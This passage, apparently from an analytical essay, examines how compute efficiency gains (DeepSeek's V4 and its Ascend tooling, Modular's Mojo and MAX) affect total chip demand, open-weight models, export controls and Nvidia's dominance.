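Token counts are also a poor measure of compute. NVIDIA says that DeepSeek's V4 models need 73% fewer operations per token than V3.2, so a service that switched could process 3.7 times as many tokens with the same compute.

DeepSeek's volume shows how large the gap can be. The company said in October 2026 that a single cluster was serving 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), but it did not say how many GPUs the cluster contained. Zephyr's estimate assumed that 97% of the tokens were cached input, 2% were new input and 1% were output. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, so reading it again takes very little calculation.

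On those assumptions, DeepSeek's GPUs did most of their work on fewer than 5 trillion tokens a day. According to DeepSeek's published speeds, each GPU can process 80,000 new input tokens or generate 16,000 output tokens per second. About 1,600 GPUs could handle the load at those speeds. At 80% of benchmark performance, which is Zephyr's figure for normal operation, it would take about 2,000. That is roughly the number of GPUs that trained V3, though the newer ones are faster. The estimate depends on Zephyr's guess about cached input, but a high share is plausible because DeepSeek designed the system to keep its caches for at least 72 hours so that agents can reuse the same material.

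Some customers have begun to limit their spending. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Such a cap limits spending but not use, so it doesn't show that demand is running out. A company that always spends up to its limit will buy ten times as many tokens when the price falls tenfold, which is an elasticity of 1. If the price fell only because each token takes less compute, the company's total use of compute stays the same. Caps like Uber's could therefore stop efficiency gains from raising total compute if most large customers adopted them. Total compute would fall only if customers spent less than their limits as prices fell, but the companies in Bain's analysis were buying better models instead.

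## What the savings mean for open models and for a few dominant companies

Total compute kept growing after DeepSeek, so AI developers still needed large numbers of chips despite the savings. The savings could still have changed who builds the models and who supplies the hardware. One can change without the other, because a cheap training method can let dozens of new developers build models while all of them buy their chips from Nvidia.

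### What publication did for other developers

Lattner told Latent Space that DeepSeek had not needed to publish its methods, and that doing so caught many people unprepared for a time. He supposed the company simply believed in openness. He credited Google with a similar choice a decade earlier, when it replaced a private AI framework with TensorFlow, which it gave away. In his account, Google reasoned that it would benefit from faster progress everywhere because it had billions of users and the researchers to make use of that progress. He could not say whether Google had been right.

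Lattner's estimate that DeepSeek brought AI forward by about six months is believable but hard to check, because nobody knows how soon other laboratories would have published the same methods. If training costs fall fourfold each year, as in Amodei's trend, six months of progress halves the cost of a model, and DeepSeek's methods could save more than that for anyone still training large dense models. But OpenAI and Google can read a published method on the same day as a startup can, so publication narrows the gap only where the leaders already had something similar in private, as some of them probably did.

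DeepSeek has also kept some of its code private. In April 2025 it declined to release its full inference engine, which depended on internal tools, and said that a small research team could not maintain a large open-source project. Riley reports that DeepInfer, the inference software DeepSeek released in October 2026, still left out the code for managing caches and balancing load, though the company explained both in a blog post.

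### Does cheaper training level the playing field?

Lattner's post suggests that efficiency breakthroughs may "even level the playing field" between small teams and giants. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect, which Epoch AI also describes, is that developers with the most compute can keep finding new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

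DeepSeek's own numbers illustrate both effects. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, Meta's 30.84 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times V3's $5.6 million. Suppose the two models are equally good and the same saving is available at any scale. The table shows what each budget buys, counted in training runs equivalent to Llama's:

| Budget for one training run | With Llama's method | With V3's method |
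|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | 0.09 | 1 |
| $62 million | 1 | 11 |
| $620 million | 10 | 110 |

A developer with $5.6 million can now build a model that used to cost far more than that, but a developer with $620 million still has about 110 times as much to spend.

An unchanged ratio matters less once extra compute no longer adds anything customers want. A business that needs invoices sorted may not care that a stronger model exists, and Lattner's phrase seems about right for markets like that. It fits badly where customers pay for the hardest work, such as long programming tasks or original research, because those customers choose the strongest model.

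Open-weight models widen access further than cheap training does, because people who download one don't have to pay for training. They still need hardware to run it. The smallest DeepInfer setup that DeepSeek describes as efficient uses 128 GPUs, 64 to read prompts and 64 to generate answers. If the hardware costs $1.50 to $6 per GPU-hour, as the investor Zephyr assumed, running this setup all year would cost between $1.7 million and $6.7 million. Most users will rent the model from a company that spreads this cost over many customers.

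### Chinese open models and the shortage of chips

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the strongest closed models by some months, a much smaller gap than "hopeless to catch up" would suggest.

American companies, including Lattner's Modular, now distribute these models. Modular advertises Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.3, both from Chinese developers, on its website. *ModCon 2026* (2026), Modular's account of its August conference, also names the Chinese developer MiniMax as a flagship customer. MiniMax's M3 model runs on Modular's software and handles billions of tokens per minute.

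But Chinese laboratories are short of chips, largely because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." They describe its work with the Chinese technology company Huawei as a trade. Huawei has AI chips, called Ascend, but no leading laboratory to prove that they work, and DeepSeek has the models and engineers to do so. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or possibly 2027. But only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks Huawei makes meet the intended specification, and it sells the rest in weaker versions.

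Efficiency helps DeepSeek do more with the chips it has, but an American competitor can apply the same published methods to far more chips. Export controls therefore limit how large a model a Chinese laboratory can train and how many customers it can serve. They do much less to stop the laboratory from matching what others achieved a year earlier, and they cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

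Rules based on training compute can also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many, while DeepSeek-V3, a model of broadly similar ability, took little more than a third of the threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings in more developers and makes the rule harder to enforce. Controls on compute still work best on the first developer to reach a new capability, because being first usually takes the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore wanted the largest developers to test their models for new dangers and share what they found, which would give governments time to prepare before the same capabilities became widely available.

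Lattner has not taken a side in this debate. He told Latent Space that geopolitics was "not exactly my strong point" and that he pushed it aside. His argument about concentration concerns the chip suppliers.

### How efficient code can deepen dependence on Nvidia

Two weeks after his post on DeepSeek, Lattner set out how Nvidia's position reinforces itself in *How did CUDA succeed?* (2025). He added more on PTX the following week in *CUDA is the incumbent, but is it any good?* (2025). Put together, the argument runs like this:

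1. Generative AI costs so much to run that even a small gain in efficiency saves a great deal of money, so developers tune their code closely to the chips they have.
2. On Nvidia's GPUs, the best results require going below CUDA to PTX, which ties the code to Nvidia even more tightly than CUDA does.
3. Code at that level often breaks on the next generation of GPUs, so teams have to rewrite their fastest kernels.
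4. Most AI research already runs on Nvidia's hardware, so they rewrite for Nvidia again. Every generation brings "deeper reliance on NVIDIA's stack."
5. Software that runs fast on several companies' chips would break the cycle.

Lattner uses DeepSeek's PTX work as an example, alongside FlashAttention-3, a widely admired program for calculating attention written only for Hopper. He praises DeepSeek, but by his own argument, the engineering that reduced the need for expensive GPUs also gave its users another reason to buy them from Nvidia.

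But having to rewrite code doesn't by itself tie anyone to Nvidia. A team that has to replace its Hopper kernels could write the new ones for another company's chip, so each new generation is also a chance to leave. Most developers stay because they rely on the libraries underneath PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Nvidia tunes itself. Lattner explains that Google and Meta were content to leave this work to Nvidia because their best engineers had more pressing things to do. A rival has to reproduce all of that work before a customer can switch without losing speed. Lattner calls CUDA a strategy for keeping competitors "perpetually two years behind" in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025).

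The same libraries burden Nvidia too. It has to rework them for each generation of GPUs, and Lattner says this is why new GPUs perform below their potential at launch. He quotes the chip designer Jim Keller, who called CUDA "a swamp, not a moat." Still, Nvidia had about 98% of the data-center GPU market by 2023, according to Lattner. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of all AI computing because it excludes non-GPU chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and it is weak evidence about the market in 2026.

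### What Mojo and MAX do

Modular's answer has two main parts, Mojo and MAX. Mojo is a programming language for writing kernels. It looks like Python, which AI researchers already know, but it gives programmers direct access to a chip's special instructions, including those for the units that multiply matrices. The compiler can translate the same source code for different chips, though programmers still write some parts separately for each one, because an Nvidia H100 and an AMD GPU are quite different inside. MAX, the layer above, takes a whole model, arranges its calculations, manages the cache and answers users' requests, and for common language models it does so without CUDA. A company moving from Nvidia to AMD would ideally keep its model and serving software and replace only the kernels that depend on the chip.

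### DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips

The best test of Lattner's diagnosis so far came from DeepSeek. On 30 September 2026 the company released a set of programming tools for Ascend chips, including libraries for multiplying matrices, calculating attention and moving data between chips. It said that each tool matched one it had already released for Nvidia, as Long Yue reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. The most important item was Ascend support for TileLang, a high-level language for writing kernels. DeepSeek had used TileLang on Nvidia's chips for most of the operations in training its V4 models, and said that every TileLang operation it used in training now had a fast version on Ascend.

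DeepSeek's explanation was close to Lattner's. The company said that an independent software ecosystem first needs a general language that is easy to program and can reach the limits of the hardware. DeepSeek had no reason to flatter Modular, so this is good independent support for Lattner's view of the problem. It is less encouraging for his product, Mojo, since DeepSeek chose a different language.

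The tools also show how much work it still takes to make code portable. DeepSeek published separate Ascend versions of its matrix and communication libraries, and Huawei's engineers helped to optimize them. All of this runs on CANN, Huawei's own software platform, according to Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek has gained a second supplier partly by tuning code for that supplier's chips as well, and few companies could afford to do that work for two suppliers.

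The October version of DeepInfer ran on Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not on Hopper, the Nvidia generation on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek had found it more worthwhile to support Huawei's new chip than Nvidia's old one. That supports Lattner's point that low-level code quickly becomes obsolete, and shows a company using a change of chip generation to bring in another supplier. At that stage, though, all of DeepSeek's published benchmarks came from Nvidia hardware, and two features that make the software's output repeatable worked only on that hardware.

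DeepSeek filled part of that gap on 1 December, when it released its production code for Ascend along with two hours of live operating data. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, most of which were already in the cache. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

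Those speeds are good for a user but are little guide to how many users each chip can serve. Revenue is a better guide, because DeepSeek charges by the token. An Ascend card earned 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318.1 yuan for an unnamed rival, according to Zhao Yunfan (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, who infers from DeepSeek's hardware requirements that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. On these figures, DeepSeek would need 2.7 Ascend cards to replace one of Nvidia's. The gap is similar for DeepSeek's attention library, which runs at 425 trillion operations per second on Ascend and 1,350 trillion on the B200 when reading prompts.

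The revenue gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the Ascend figure assumes 80% load. Nvidia's 318.1 yuan is about $47, and 80% of that is $38, which is what DeepSeek reported in October. If the Nvidia figure assumes full load, Ascend would earn 46% of Nvidia's revenue per card at equal load, rather than 37%.

In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article for China's state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) presents the release as proof that Chinese hardware can support high-performance AI services. That is fair for running a model, at least when the buyer can get enough cards. An Ascend card that does 37% of the work is a reasonable purchase if it costs less than 37% as much, or if export controls prevent the buyer from getting the alternative. Training a model is harder. Zhao Yunfan cites several reports that DeepSeek will train its next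 major model on the next generation of Ascend chips, which would challenge Nvidia more seriously if it succeeded.

### How many chips Modular supports

In June 2025 Lattner graded his own company, Modular, in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?* (2025). He gave it full marks for running on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but admitted it had yet to prove itself on more specialized AI chips. The interview that month came with a claim that Modular's software on AMD's MI325 roughly matched the performance of Nvidia's H200. The H200 was running vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, so the test compared software as well as chips.

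By August 2026 Modular had added support for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and two lines of AI chip from Qualcomm. It said this had taken less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort. In the most persuasive case, a small team of engineers from another company, HTEC, did most of the TPU work in a few months. Lattner's problem at Google was getting models to run on TPUs at all, so this is progress on the issue he cares about most.

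But only Nvidia and AMD GPUs were handling customers' requests at that point. Modular promised to bring the other chips into production over the following months, but gave no speeds for them in its announcement. Customers would not have much freedom to switch if a model ran on five kinds of chip but ran slowly on three of them. The fair test would compare Mojo code on each chip with specialists' best handwritten code for that chip.

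### Who owns the remedy

Lattner's company, Modular, was selling software meant to give the industry the independence from Nvidia that he said it needed, but for a time the license worked against that goal. A user on Modular's forum pointed this out in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*. As the user read the terms, companies could use the software freely on any number of Nvidia GPUs, but had to contact Modular before running it on more than eight devices of other makes in production. Modular may have had a sound business reason to charge for use on other hardware, since customers who want to leave Nvidia have the most to gain from its product.

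Modular has since removed that objection. It dropped the restrictions on devices in August 2026 and released Mojo's compiler and tools under the Apache 2.0 license, as it announced in *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*. Anyone, including Qualcomm's competitors, can now use, change and redistribute the language. In October it published the rest of MAX's source code and allowed companies to build commercial products on it without paying fees.

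A year before Qualcomm bought his company, Modular, Lattner wrote that AI software "can't be unified by any single hardware vendor," because vendors build good software for their own chips and the field is much wider than that. He named Qualcomm among those vendors. Qualcomm could now favor its own chips without dropping support for anyone else's, by assigning the best engineers to its own and delaying work on the rest.

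Both companies have publicly addressed this concern. When the deal closed, Qualcomm said that Modular's commitment to an open ecosystem would continue, with leading performance across many kinds of chip. Modular went further in August, promising to keep optimizing for hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm's. It is also planning an alliance in which other chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers would help shape the platform. These promises are welcome but vague, since neither company has said how quickly it will support a competitor's new chip or who would settle a dispute.

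The licenses offer firmer protection, though more for Mojo than for MAX. If Qualcomm neglected Mojo, other companies could develop the code themselves. MAX is "source available" rather than open source, so people can read and modify the code, but only on terms the owner sets. In *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*, Modular explains that it wrote those terms partly to guard against incompatible versions. That is a reasonable concern for software meant to unify the industry, but the terms also give Qualcomm more control over MAX than a rival chipmaker would probably like.
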